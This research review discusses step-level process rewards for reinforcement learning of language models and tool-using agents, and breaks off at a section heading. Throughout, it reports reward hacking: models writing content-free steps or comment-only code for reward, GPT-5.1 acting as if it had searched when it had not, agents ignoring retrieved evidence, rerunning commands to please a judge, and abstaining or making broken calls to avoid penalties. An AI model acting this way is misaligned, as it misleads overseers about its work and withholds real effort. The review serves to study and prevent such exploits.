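If the scorer gives a step twice the probability that the reference model does, the step's reward is β ln 2, or about 0.69β, where the constant β sets the scale. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so these logarithmic rewards add up to the score of the whole answer. Training the scorer to give correct answers high scores and wrong answers low ones therefore also produces a score for every step.

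*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out a weakness in this approach. The labels specify the total score for a finished answer, but not how to divide it among the steps. Training then uses scores for unfinished answers, which the scorer never learned to judge directly.

Updating the scorer should help against an exploit like the empty sentence. Once the policy starts writing it, the answer check marks those attempts wrong, and the next update lowers their score. But the correction comes only after the exploit has appeared, and it doesn't work on exploits that also pass the answer check. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) notes that PRIME applies only to tasks with right-or-wrong outcomes.

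*ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PRIME averaged 48.2% on three sets of mathematics problems, while a model of the same size trained with GRPO and no reasoning score averaged 48.0%. The researchers trained the GRPO model themselves but not the PRIME model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of PRIME. It also measures only accuracy, so it cannot show whether updating the scorer prevents exploitation.

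### Counting the reasoning score only when the program works

In a method first published as *Posterior-GRPO*, Fan and colleagues train models to write programs and reward the reasoning only when the program passes every test. A learned scorer gives the whole reasoning text one score between 0 and 1, so this is a process reward but not a dense one. An attempt earns 1 for the right format, and a program that passes earns another 1 plus the reasoning score.

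A failed program can therefore earn at most 1, and a successful one earns at least 2. If the reasoning score always counted, a failed program with perfectly rated reasoning would earn 2, as much as a successful program with the lowest-rated reasoning.

Fan and colleagues tested for exploitation by removing the requirement that a program pass every test before its reasoning score counts. The reasoning score then rose to nearly 1.0 within 50 training steps, while performance on programming problems stagnated. With the requirement in place, the score rose gradually and performance improved with it. Weighting the reasoning score by the share of tests passed worked less well than requiring a program to pass them all.

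Accuracy also improved. On a set of programming benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 50.4% before training, 54.9% after training without the reasoning score and 58.5% after training with it. Given pairs of better and worse reasoning, the scorer chose the better one only 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The restriction does not fully protect accuracy. Without the format reward, a policy that always succeeds with a reasoning score of 0.5 earns 1.5 on average, while one that succeeds 80% of the time with a reasoning score of 0.9 earns 0.8 × 1.9 = 1.52. A model could therefore gain by giving up some correct answers for higher reasoning scores. The method also does not help when every attempt fails, because none of them receives a reasoning score.

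### Using step scores when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* uses step scores only when every attempt at a problem fails. If some attempts succeed, it trains on the outcome check alone. Before training, its 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of MATH problems and 82.9% of problems in a harder set.

The table gives that model's average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems after training with different rewards.

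| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome check only | 24.8% |
| Product of PRM scores only | 10.0% |
| Outcome check, with the product of PRM scores when every attempt fails | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step rewards only | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

Limiting when the PRM scores counted made the biggest difference. The product of PRM scores was disastrous as the only reward, but slightly better than the outcome check alone when used only as a fallback. VeriGate itself beat the outcome check by 3.0 percentage points, with about two-thirds of the gain coming from a single test, AMC. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was 1.6 points.

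VeriGate relies on the PRM for problems that the model cannot yet solve, much the same conditions in which Tiwari and colleagues saw it fail. Its main protection is that it adds up the scores from each step onwards and compares that sum with the others in the group, much as GRPO compares whole attempts. A habit that raises all these sums by the same amount leaves the advantages unchanged, so the model gains nothing from it.

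This does not rule out padding, which raises the sums of some attempts more than others. Suppose one failed attempt has three steps scored 0.9 and another has ten trivial steps scored 0.8. Adding up the scores from each step to the end gives 2.7, 1.8 and 0.9 for the short attempt, and values from 8.0 down to 0.8 for the long one. The average over all 13 steps is 3.8, so all three steps of the short attempt get negative advantages, while the first six trivial steps get positive ones. Training on this group would favour the padded attempt, at least until an attempt succeeded and the outcome check took over.

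The VeriGate paper also tests for exploitation, using 2,969 MATH problems on which every attempt still failed after a first round of training. When the reward was the product of PRM scores, it rose quickly while the share of correct answers stayed almost flat. VeriGate produced far fewer wrong answers with high PRM scores. Correct answers remained rare with every method, so the test provides little evidence about whether VeriGate's higher scores reflected better solutions.

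The developers also scored the models' answers with a second PRM that they had not used in training. The model trained on the product of PRM scores averaged 0.51 on its training PRM but 0.03 on the second. VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 on its training PRM and 0.14 on the second, which suggests that it exploited the particular errors of its PRM much less. But the two models gave correct answers about equally often, 1.7% of the time for the model trained on the product and 1.6% for VeriGate's.

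The model still learned something useful from the hard problems, despite the exploitation. Trained only on those 2,969 problems, it scored 36.4% on MATH-500 with the product of PRM scores and 35.0% with VeriGate. It scored 20.0% with the outcome check, which gave it very little to learn from.

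## Do tool-using agents exploit rewards for single turns and tool calls?

Language-model agents can search the web, run commands, and look up or change records in a database. Software can easily log these calls, so a designer can reward them without training a PRM. But the log shows only that the agent made a call and perhaps that the call succeeded, not whether the agent needed or used the result. An agent can therefore earn rewards by making unnecessary calls, repeating calls, or citing documents that didn't influence its answer.

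*CodeDance* (2025) trained a model to reason about images by writing code. When every successful tool call earned a reward, the model sometimes submitted code that contained only comments, which runs without errors but does nothing. OpenAI found a related habit in GPT-5.1, according to a passage quoted by the forum user Jayjader. A training bug had rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and the model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched.

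### Rewarding more calls or fewer

A reward can also discourage tool use altogether. *S1-VL* (2026) trained a model to answer scientific questions about images, and at first gave a perfect tool score to attempts with no tool calls. The model stopped using tools. *S1-VL* then changed the tool score to zero for no calls, a perfect score for one call, and less for two or more, and added a bonus for using any tool. The model no longer avoided tools, although it could still earn a perfect tool score with one pointless call.

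Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, compared rewards that push in both directions. Each of their training tasks consists of several sub-tasks with known answers. If an agent solves k of n sub-tasks with c tool calls, its scores are

recall = k/n

precision = k/c

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2k/(n + c)

ignoring a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For a task with four sub-tasks, the scores look like this:

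| Attempt | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves all four with 4 calls | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Solves all four with 12 calls | 1 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| Solves one with 1 call | 0.25 | 1 | 0.4 |

When recall was the only reward, the agent made more and more calls until training collapsed. The extra calls earned nothing by themselves, so this was not farming, but they carried no penalty and any of them might solve another sub-task. When precision was the only reward, the number of turns dropped sharply, and training later collapsed too. One safe call that solves one sub-task earns as much precision as a complete solution, so the agent had little reason to continue.

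Training with F1 remained stable. Under this reward, another call raises the expected score only if its chance of solving a new sub-task is more than half the current F1. For example, an agent that has solved two of four sub-tasks with four calls has an F1 of 0.5, so another call helps only if its chance of success is above 25%. Reinforcement learning with this reward raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score from 48.5% to 58.1% on BFCL, a separate test of multi-turn tool use.

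All three rewards cover the whole run, so none is a step reward. The experiment shows that rewarding a badly chosen count can push tool use to either extreme even when the agent receives only one reward per run.

### Searching without using the results

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied research agents, which answer questions by searching for and reading documents. They describe a failure called tool-call hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward with well-formed calls and correct answers even though its reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return. They argue that search tools are especially prone to this. It is hard to tell from an answer whether the agent ignored a document, whereas a program that crashes or returns a wrong number is easy to notice.

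DeepResearcher, an existing agent, was retrained with a larger set of tools. Its reward depended on correct formatting and a correct final answer, so it had no step reward to exploit. After training, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and only 3.2% to the browser, which reads the pages found by search, so the agent worked mostly from titles and short excerpts.

An agent can rely on one tool and still use its results. Ma and colleagues tested more directly whether DeepResearcher ignores results by replacing the text of a search result with the single word "content". The agent wrote that it had found the information and carried on. They say it often behaved this way, but they show only one step and give no rate.

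Their remedy is to reward the agent for using evidence. After each tool result, the agent must declare whether the result was helpful and, if so, list the documents it relies on. It earns +1 if the declaration is consistent and the documents exist, and −1 otherwise. On its own, this reward would be easy to exploit, because an agent could call every result unhelpful, or cite a real document it had ignored, and still earn +1 each time.

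Ma and colleagues therefore also check whether the declaration depends on the evidence. They choose one step from the attempt, replace the cited documents with unrelated text, and measure the model's probability of declaring the result helpful. The agent's reward is the drop in that probability, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.2 earns 0.7 and no change earns nothing. When the agent has called a result unhelpful, they instead insert a passage that looks relevant and reward an increase in the probability.

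A third reward scores the answer. Early in training, it depends mainly on whether another language model judges that the cited documents support the answer. As the agent gets more questions right, the weight shifts to whether the answer is correct. The agent's total reward is the average of the three. GRPO uses this total for the whole attempt, so this is a process reward but not a dense one.

On each of seven question sets, a language-model judge marked more of the agent's answers correct than DeepResearcher's, by 4.2 to 10.6 percentage points, with both using the same tools. A similar judge supplied part of the training reward, so the agent may have learned to write answers that score well with such a judge whether or not they are correct. When Ma and colleagues instead measured how closely each answer's wording matched the reference answer, the agent still led on all seven sets, by 0.6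 to 7.6 points.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new rewards, because Ma and colleagues first trained their agent on examples written with GPT-5. Those examples alone don't account for the agent's final performance, though. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several documents, the judge marked 45.5% of the agent's answers correct before reinforcement learning and 67.2% afterwards. Adding an irrelevant tool also hurt the final agent less than it hurt DeepResearcher. On a biomedical test, the final agent's score fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9 to 31.8.

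The evidence check still doesn't test whether the answer depends on the documents, only whether the declaration does. An agent could therefore learn to judge documents accurately and then answer from memory. The reward for supported answers reduces the incentive to do this, but an answer from memory that agrees with the documents earns the same reward as one drawn from them.

### When the scorer keeps approving

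Designers can't write a rule for every useful action, so some train a PRM to score an agent's turns. Sanjiban Choudhury did this in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, using ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. The agent has 30 turns per task.

Choudhury had the agent attempt the same tasks many times, then labeled each action with the average return of the attempts in which the agent had taken that action in that situation. This average estimates the action's Q-value. During training, the agent wrote different responses to the same situation, and the algorithm made the response with the higher score more likely. Because the method compared only responses to the same situation, it avoided the double counting that can occur when a trainer adds up Q-values.

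The agent still exploited the PRM's errors. With a PRM trained on 10,000 attempts, the agent's success rate reached 82% and then fell to 70% after 400 training steps, while the PRM's scores on validation tasks kept rising. The game, not the PRM, determined whether an attempt succeeded.

Choudhury also looked for a way to detect this without measuring success, by checking whether several PRMs trained on different parts of the data would start to disagree when the agent's behaviour became unfamiliar. All their scores kept rising, probably because the PRMs had learned similar errors.

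Retraining the PRM on the agent's latest attempts worked better. Over three rounds, the success rate of a 3-billion-parameter model rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, then 85.8% and 88.1%. So step rewards were very useful on this task, as long as Choudhury stopped each round in time and updated the PRM.

Choudhury also tried combining the PRM's training labels with advantages under an existing policy that succeeded 65% of the time. Without these advantages, the success rate of an agent trained on limited data fell from 64% to 32% before recovering. Adding them made its improvement much steadier, and it reached 82%. Choudhury attributes the early fall to noisy scores, so it is better evidence of a poor signal than of exploitation. The advantages came from 70,000 attempts by the existing policy, compared with 10,000 for the ordinary labels, so the extra data could explain some of the improvement.

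### Telling an agent to maximise its reward

*GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could raise a process reward when instructed to do so. The agents build models that use tables of data to predict outcomes, such as which customers will leave a bank. Before penalties, the reward is 55% predictive performance, 30% code quality and related checks, and 15% planning. A separate hidden test scores the final model on a scale where 0 is a trivial baseline and 1 is a stronger reference model.

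The table compares agents that received special instructions with agents that did the same tasks without them.

| Instruction | Attempts | Change in process reward | Change in hidden-test quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the reward | 480 | +0.003 | −0.050 |
| Maximise the reward, given the names of the criteria | 480 | +0.014 | −0.039 |
| Treat the reward as the only goal and don't solve the task | 120 | −0.027 | −0.083 |

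The agents gained almost nothing, partly because the reward depends heavily on predictive performance. An agent that neglects the task usually loses more reward than it gains from a neater plan or cleaner code. When Tsymbalov and colleagues counted only the rewards for working steps and swapped the weights for performance and code, the first two instructions raised the reward by 0.021 and 0.026. This only rescored the same attempts, so the hidden-test results did not change.

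This experiment tested prompting without training the models, and each agent could take at most eight actions per attempt. A training algorithm can use thousands of attempts and reinforce any trick that works, including one that the agent could not have planned. The small gains are therefore weak evidence about how an agent trained on this reward would behave. The loss of quality is also weak evidence of exploitation, because the extra instructions may have distracted the agents.

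Even without these instructions, a higher reward did not always mean better work. Of the seven main ways of organising the agents' work, the one without set stages had the highest average reward, 0.647, but the lowest hidden-test quality, 0.527. About 31% of its attempts did not end in a valid submission. Within individual tasks, reward predicted quality somewhat better, and the correlation was positive but usually weak on nine of the ten tasks.

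### A rewarded step that training discourages

Step rewards can also lower performance even when agents don't exploit them. In *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026) trained customer service agents on airline tasks from the Tau-Bench benchmark. A language model plays the customer, and the agent succeeds if the airline's database ends up in the correct state. The researchers first chose step rewards that seemed reasonable, then revised them.

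| Turn | First reward | Revised reward |
|---|---|---|
| Call that exactly matches the reference solution | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Call that partly matches it | 0.5 to 0.99 | 0.5 or more |
| Looking up information | 0.3 | 0 |
| Other change to the database | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| Call that causes an error | −0.1 | −0.1 |

A 30-billion-parameter model solved 58% of the test tasks before training, 68% after training with the outcome reward alone, and 54% after training with the first set of step rewards.

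The first set of rewards may be harder to exploit than it looks. Ten different lookups would earn 3 in total, more than two correct database changes would, but the training algorithm, a version of GRPO for tasks with several turns, does not simply add up these rewards. It first compares each reward with those that other attempts at the same task earned on the same turn. If all four attempts look something up on their third turn, each earns 0.3, and every lookup gets an advantage of zero. In Modecrua and colleagues' data, the average advantage of a lookup at this stage was only +0.05.

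The algorithm then adds the advantage for the final outcome. In a failed attempt, this might be −0.87, giving the lookup a total of −0.82 before the algorithm adds the advantages of later turns. Training then makes the lookup less likely, even though it earned a positive reward. Modecrua and colleagues report an average total of −0.65 for lookups. This average probably covers mainly failed attempts, because lookups were about as common in successful attempts, where the outcome adds a positive advantage.

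An outcome reward alone also discourages lookups in failed attempts, because it gives every turn in them the same negative advantage. This mismatch therefore can't explain much of the 14-point gap between the two trained models, and Modecrua and colleagues attribute only about 5% to it. They attribute about 70% to the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model and was three times as high in the run with the outcome reward alone.

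They attribute the remaining 25% to step rewards spreading training over routine turns. They estimate that with the outcome reward alone, 86.4% of the training signal went to turns with fully or partly correct calls. With step rewards, this share fell to 47.5%, while 26.5% went to lookups and other database changes.

By this estimate, the learning rate accounts for about 10 of the 14 points and the step rewards for about 4. The test had only 50 tasks, with four attempts at each, so chance alone could produce a difference of 4 points. Measuring the split directly would require training the model with each reward at the same learning rate. Earlier reports had also questioned the grading of the airline tasks, and Tian and colleagues excluded those tasks from their own evaluation for that reason.

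A 4-billion-parameter model also did worse with step rewards, solving 57.3% of the tasks compared with 64.6% with the outcome reward alone. But Modecrua and colleagues measured the outcome-only model after 60 training steps, shortly before its performance declined, and the step-reward model after 116, so this comparison may also exaggerate the harm from step rewards.

Modecrua and colleagues revised the rewards after measuring how strongly each kind of turn was associated with success in 5,952 attempts. They set the reward for lookups to zero because lookups did not distinguish successes from failures. They also gave less weight to the separate outcome advantage and checked that the combined advantages had the intended signs. With these changes, the larger model solved 69.5% of the test tasks and the smaller one 66.7%, slightly more than with the outcome reward alone. These gains are too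 small to show that step rewards were better, but the revised rewards no longer appeared to harm performance.

### Telling the difference in a training log

If an agent is exploiting a reward for lookups, the number of lookups and the step reward should rise while success stalls or falls. If training is mistakenly discouraging lookups, they should become less common even though each one still receives a positive reward. Logging the average advantage for each kind of action makes this easier to spot. A lookup that receives a reward of 0.3 but has a negative average advantage points to a problem in how the algorithm combines the rewards.

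Choudhury's agent fits the first pattern, because its PRM scores rose while its success rate fell. Modecrua and colleagues' log looks more like slow learning. With step rewards, the rate of correct calls, the rewarded actions that mattered most, still rose, but by only 0.15 percentage points every ten training steps, compared with 0.63 with the outcome reward alone.

An increase in tool calls does not by itself show that an agent is exploiting a reward for them. In Tian and colleagues' recall-only run, the agent made many more calls even though no call directly earned a reward. To identify exploitation, it helps to check whether the extra calls account for the rise in reward and whether the agent completes more tasks.

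The success rate in the training log can also mislead. Modecrua and colleagues' two runs each succeeded in about 56% of training attempts, where the model chose its tokens partly at random. The 14-point gap between them appeared only on the separate test, where the model always chose the most likely next token. Trainers therefore need to measure success regularly on separate tasks, with the same settings they plan to use after training.

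## Do penalties and machine-checked progress hold up better?

Software can often detect an agent's mistakes more reliably than its progress. If a phone agent breaks a rule by calling someone at midnight, software can detect this from the time of the call. It is much harder to tell whether a call has brought a billing dispute closer to a settlement. Li and Shi (2026) therefore argue in *RLVP* that designers should use step signals mostly to penalise bad moves, alongside an outcome reward for completing the task.

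In RLVP, a program checks each action against written rules. It gives a penalty for a violation and a credit for doing something a rule requires, such as reading a file before overwriting it. The penalties cover rules that an outcome reward cannot teach. For example, an agent may settle a dispute even if it calls outside business hours or skips the bank's identity checks, and such shortcuts can raise its success rate.

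### When every attempt fails or succeeds

GRPO learns only from differences between attempts at the same task. Li and Shi describe these differences by their variance, the average squared distance from the group's mean. If O is an attempt's outcome reward, Φ its step score and β the weight of that score, the total reward is R = O + βΦ, and

Var(R) = Var(O) + β² Var(Φ) + 2β Cov(O, Φ)

The covariance, Cov(O, Φ), is positive when successful attempts tend to have higher step scores. If all attempts fail or all succeed, O is the same throughout the group, so the first and last terms are zero and the model can learn only from differences in the step scores.

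Penalties usually create differences in reward between attempts early in training, because the agent breaks a rule in some attempts and not in others. Progress rewards create them only if some attempts get further than others, which may never happen on a hard task.

The formula measures how much the rewards differ, but not whether the differences favour the right behaviour. A PRM that overrates empty sentences also creates variance. Giving the step score a small weight offers little protection, because GRPO magnifies even small differences when every attempt has the same outcome.

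### Fewer violations

Li and Shi trained models on system administration and customer service tasks, with rules such as not repeating a request that has just been refused. Models rewarded only for outcomes solved the tasks but broke rules in nearly every attempt. With the step rewards added, models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters broke rules in almost no attempts, and their success rate remained high. The agents took about as many actions as before, so they had not become passive.

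Besides applying penalties, the researchers gave credit for required actions, began with a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour, and phased out the step rewards once the agent followed the rules. Without the credits and demonstrations, training did not reliably produce agents that both succeeded and complied.

They also trained a 4-billion-parameter model on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, and penalized destructive commands. The table gives averages over five runs.

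| Measure | Outcome reward and penalties | Outcome reward only |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per attempt | 0.66 | 3.71 |
| Tasks solved | 9.7% | 12.2% |
| Productive actions per attempt | about 13 | about 4 |

The penalties greatly reduced harmful commands without making the agent less active. The difference in success between the two agents was smaller than the variation between runs, but both solved so few tasks that this is weak evidence about how much penalties would reduce a capable agent's success.

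### Doing nothing

An agent that can only be penalised does best by doing nothing. Li and Shi showed this with a 30-billion-parameter model that wrote proofs in Lean, a proof assistant that checks each step automatically. When they only penalised steps that caused errors, the model's success rate fell to about zero in all three runs. When they combined the penalty with credit for progress, two runs collapsed and one reached perfect success.

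Three rewards without penalties worked in every run, including one that gave credit for any valid proof step, which the researchers had classed as easy to exploit. In this test, penalties were less reliable than positive rewards. This is probably because finding a proof involves trying steps that may fail, so penalising errors, unlike banning midnight calls, discourages the work itself.

Adding an outcome reward gives the agent a reason to act, but penalties can still outweigh it early in training. Suppose success earns 1, each error subtracts 0.1, and the agent makes three errors per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time. Trying earns 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 on average, less than the 0 it would earn by doing nothing. An agent that always succeeded despite three errors would earn 0.7, so the best policy is still to try. Giving up before becoming good enough is therefore a learner failure.

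Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, studied a similar failure in models that answer questions. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer lost λ, and declining to answer earned 0. Answering scores better on average than declining when the chance of being right exceeds λ/(1 + λ), which is 80% if λ is 4. With that penalty, answering an easy question with a 95% chance of success earns 0.75 on average, while answering a hard one with a 20% chance loses 3.

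The best policy answers the easy questions and declines the hard ones. But a model that answers everything loses 1.125 per question when half the questions are hard, so declining everything is also an improvement. The model uses the same parameters for both kinds of question, so learning to decline the hard ones can make it decline the easy ones too.

This happened to a 1.5-billion-parameter model in all three runs. On 500 questions it could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from about 1 to less than 0.01 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. In a comparison where the hard questions no longer contributed to the reward signal, the model kept answering. A 7-billion-parameter model, trained once, also stopped answering within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000.

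Che and colleagues chose a mix of questions on which answering everything would lose reward, so the experiment does not show how common the failure is. The failure can be hard to notice because the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops answering. To prevent it, they make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, and withhold low-confidence answers only after deployment.

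Similar behaviour has occurred in a commercial product. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to avoid a negative reward by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. The rate of edits fell sharply before the team changed the reward.

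*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties for tool calls early in training can likewise teach an agent to avoid tools. *TreeFlex* (2026) reduces the incentive to give up by applying step penalties only to successful attempts. Every failed attempt earns zero, even one with no mistakes. But this means the penalties provide no information when every attempt fails, which is one of the cases where Li and Shi most want to use them.

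### Rewarding verified progress

If a conventional program can already solve a task, it can also check every step an agent takes. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) uses such solvers to reward an agent for taking the solver's action or an equally good one. Most tasks given to language-model agents have no such solver.

Lean offers a more limited check by tracking the goals a proof still has to meet. Li and Shi rewarded each verified step that reduced the number of goals. They trained models on algebra problems from miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, with five runs per setting.

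| Model size | Reward | Iterations to 90% success | Runs that diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Outcome and progress | 4.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 4 billion | Outcome only | 7.0 | 1 of 5 |
| 30 billion | Outcome and progress | 5.4 | 0 of 5 |
| 30 billion | Outcome only | 8.5 | 3 of 5 |
| 30 billion | Outcome only, with a more stable optimiser | 19.2 | 0 of 5 |

The averages leave out the runs that diverged. The remaining runs all ended with average success of at least 97%, so the progress reward made training faster and more reliable but hardly changed the final result. An earlier single run had suggested a larger speed-up, but the effect reversed when the researchers repeated it.

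Other experiments with Lean found smaller benefits or none. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) gave failed proofs a step reward of −0.05 for each step before the first error and −0.1 for each step from the error on. On miniF2F, their main model proved 56.7% of theorems within 64 attempts before this training, 56.8% after training on step rewards alone, about 57.9% after training on outcomes alone, and 59.2% after training with both rewards. On ProofNet, another set of theorems, the step rewards made no difference with 64 attempts.

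*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) found that a reward for reducing the number of goals worked slightly worse than one based only on whether the proof succeeded. It applied the progress reward only to successful proofs, so this reward could not help when every attempt failed.

An agent could also exploit a reward based on counting goals. A proof step can split one goal into several, and Li and Shi describe a reward for reducing the number of goals but no matching penalty for increasing it. Without one, an agent could split goals unnecessarily and earn reward for closing each part, much as the bicycle agent earned reward by riding in circles. If the models did this, it did little harm, since they learned to solve almost every problem. Potential-based shaping would remove the incentive by penalizing new goals.

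On software repair tasks, the progress reward had no effect because the agent made no measurable progress. The natural measure of progress is the share of hidden tests that the repaired program newly passes. In two-thirds of the 48 tasks that Li and Shi examined, only one test was failing at the start, so partial progress was impossible. A 30-billion-parameter model made 156 attempts at the other tasks without fixing any tests. The researchers recommend running a few attempts before training to check whether some make more progress than others.

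Li and Shi also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on software repair, with rewards for editing code and running tests and penalties for repeating failed commands or leaving edits untested. In two runs, it ended up running tests 7.6 and 12.9 times per attempt but solved essentially no tasks. They interpret this as better engineering discipline and point out that the penalised actions also became less common. However, a rise in rewarded actions without a rise in success is also consistent with exploitation.

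### General rules and learned judges

In an appendix, Li and Shi examine tasks where the rules do not capture what success requires. Their airline customer service agent had to work out which permitted change a customer wanted. General rules, such as confirming before changing a booking, led the agent to stop making risky tool calls. Rules based on the airline's own policies prevented this, but on average they did no better than the outcome reward alone.

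The researchers also had the model judge its own actions. On a set of customer service tasks, this judge found every violation that the written rules found, but about 6% of the violations it reported were false. They used either the rules or the judge to assign penalties during training.

| Source of penalties | Violations per attempt | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 0.38 | 33% |
| Judge that changes with the agent | 0.94 | 0% |
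| Frozen judge | 0.93 | 0% |

On the airline tasks, the judge predicted which attempts would fail better than the rules did, with an F1 of 0.63 compared with 0.23. But when the judge supplied the step reward, the agent's training reward fell to zero.

Li and Shi conclude that the agent learns to game the judge, but their results do not show the judge's scores rising while the agent's behaviour gets worse. The results are better evidence that the judge gave a poor signal. The rules did not work reliably either. Their success rate over three runs was 33%, with a reported standard deviation of 47 percentage points, which suggests that one run succeeded and two failed.

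### Checks that only subtract

*Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) uses a learned judge but adds automatic penalties to protect it. Its agents repair software and carry out command-line tasks. An agent first writes a plan, which other language models divide into stages with conditions written in Lean. The agent passes a stage if its actions meet that stage's conditions. Code checks some conditions, and a language-model judge checks the rest.

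The judge creates an opportunity for exploitation. If a condition calls for repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, the agent can rerun the same test command several times without fixing anything. Wang and colleagues therefore penalise six kinds of step:

- running the same command for the third time in a row
- running a command that does nothing
- printing fixed text from the command line
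- running a script that only prints fixed text
- taking no action on a turn before the last
- repeating a command within a stage without having changed anything

Avoiding these steps earns no reward, so an agent cannot use the checks to collect extra reward. To test them, Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model for 30 steps with and without the checks. It solved 44.0% of a set of software repair tasks before training, 49.4% after training without the checks, and 56.0% after training with them. The penalised repetitions rose to 66.8% above the untrained model's level without the checks and almost disappeared with them.

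The agent trained without the checks therefore exploited the judge but still improved at the task. The outcome reward probably helped, since a failed attempt could not earn as much as a successful one. The full reward for a step depends on both the attempt and the stage:

| Result of the attempt | Stage passed | Stage failed |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Failed | −0.8 | −1.2 |

If a check flags a step, the step's reward is capped at −1. Repeating steps does not increase the reward, because training averages over the steps in each stage. Wang and colleagues also use these step rewards only when every attempt at a task fails or at least 75% succeed. Otherwise, every step receives only the outcome reward.

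Limiting the size of the stage reward gives less protection when every attempt fails. GRPO then magnifies the gap between rewards of −0.8 and −1.2, so the stage verdicts determine what training favours, except at steps the checks flag.

Wang and colleagues estimate that 4.8% of stage verdicts are wrong, most often because the judge sees only part of a long stage. They used another language model to make this estimate and checked a small sample of its assessments.

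### What the checks miss

Repeated commands nearly disappeared, which shows that the checks worked against exploits on the list. This is little evidence about other exploits, which the checks do not count. For instance, an agent might meaningfully change a command each time without making progress. Cheng and colleagues saw something similar when a model learned to evade their repetition detector by changing its wording.

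Li and Shi also wrote their penalties by hand, which requires knowing the likely mistakes in advance. On one set of file-handling tasks, replacing these penalties with three general rules worked almost as well. The rules were based on error codes and whether each tool observes, changes or verifies something, or ends the task. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) avoids a list of rules by penalising any action that returns an observation the agent has already seen. But the agent could usually repeat a command that prints the exact time without being penalised, because the output changes, and it could be penalised for running a useful second test.

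Stage conditions can also miss something the task requires. In one example from Wang and colleagues, an agent had to write text-replacement rules that generate legal chess moves. After 80 training steps, it passed five of six stages, including final verification, but only two of the four tests. Its plan had left out the rule that a king may not castle out of check. Stage rewards apply only to carrying out the plan, while planning receives the outcome reward, so the agent has little direct incentive to write an easier plan.

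These rewards also give the agent little reason to do nothing. An agent that stops immediately fails both the task and its stages and earns −1.2, the lowest possible reward, so penalising bad steps cannot make stopping better than continuing.

### What the two methods share

Both methods penalise specific actions that a program can recognise, such as deleting a database or running the same command three times. Li and Shi advise against penalising a lack of progress, because an agent can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps. Wang and colleagues come closer to penalising a lack of progress, since they penalise turns without an action, but their outcome and stage rewards still give the agent a reason to continue.

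Both methods rely on an outcome reward to make the agent pursue the task. The experiments support this condition best, since every run with only penalties collapsed. The designer still has to choose penalties small enough to give an agent that often fails a reason to keep trying.

The total reward an agent can earn from steps also needs a limit. Wang and colleagues set one directly and average over steps. Li and Shi set no explicit limit on the total, but their main method phases out the step rewards. On one set of tasks, agents trained without this phase-out drifted towards long attempts with excessive rule-following. Metoyer's agents with a free reset showed that a limit is not enough by itself.

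Finally, agents should be rewarded only for progress that the task requires. A Lean proof is complete only when no goals remain, so reducing their number is closely tied to success. But a customer service agent can follow every general rule about confirming and checking without making the change the customer wants. Modecrua and colleagues stopped rewarding lookups for a similar reason.

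## Does judging each step on its own prevent exploits that span several steps?

A program can easily detect when an agent runs the same command three times in a row. But some exploits take several steps that each look acceptable alone, and designers can hardly list these in advance. They can instead judge each step and train the agent on it separately, so that the agent gains nothing by setting up a later payoff.

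### The case for supervising steps

Stuhlmüller and Byun, whose organisation Ought was building an AI research assistant, make a safety argument for this approach in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022). They call a system process-based if people can understand how it divides up a task and directly supervise its reasoning steps. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, even without having watched very similar telescopes succeed.

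Stuhlmüller and Byun argue that long-term goals are hard to specify. Nobody can write down an objective such as avoiding all side effects that people would dislike if they understood them, so designers use measures of whether things seem good. More capable systems put more effort into raising those measures. If the easiest way to do this is to compromise a sensor or corrupt an institution, Stuhlmüller and Byun expect that some system eventually will. They think people may avoid this by building each component for a role they understand and judging it on how well it fills that role.

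In their version, the components stay separate. To answer questions, one neural network might write search queries, another extract relevant passages, and a third summarise them. People would train each network on demonstrations or feedback for its own job. Training the query writer on ratings of the final answer instead would move the system towards outcome supervision. Stuhlmüller and Byun expect strong pressure to do this, because training a whole system on one measure can almost always improve that measure.

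### How a later payoff gets in

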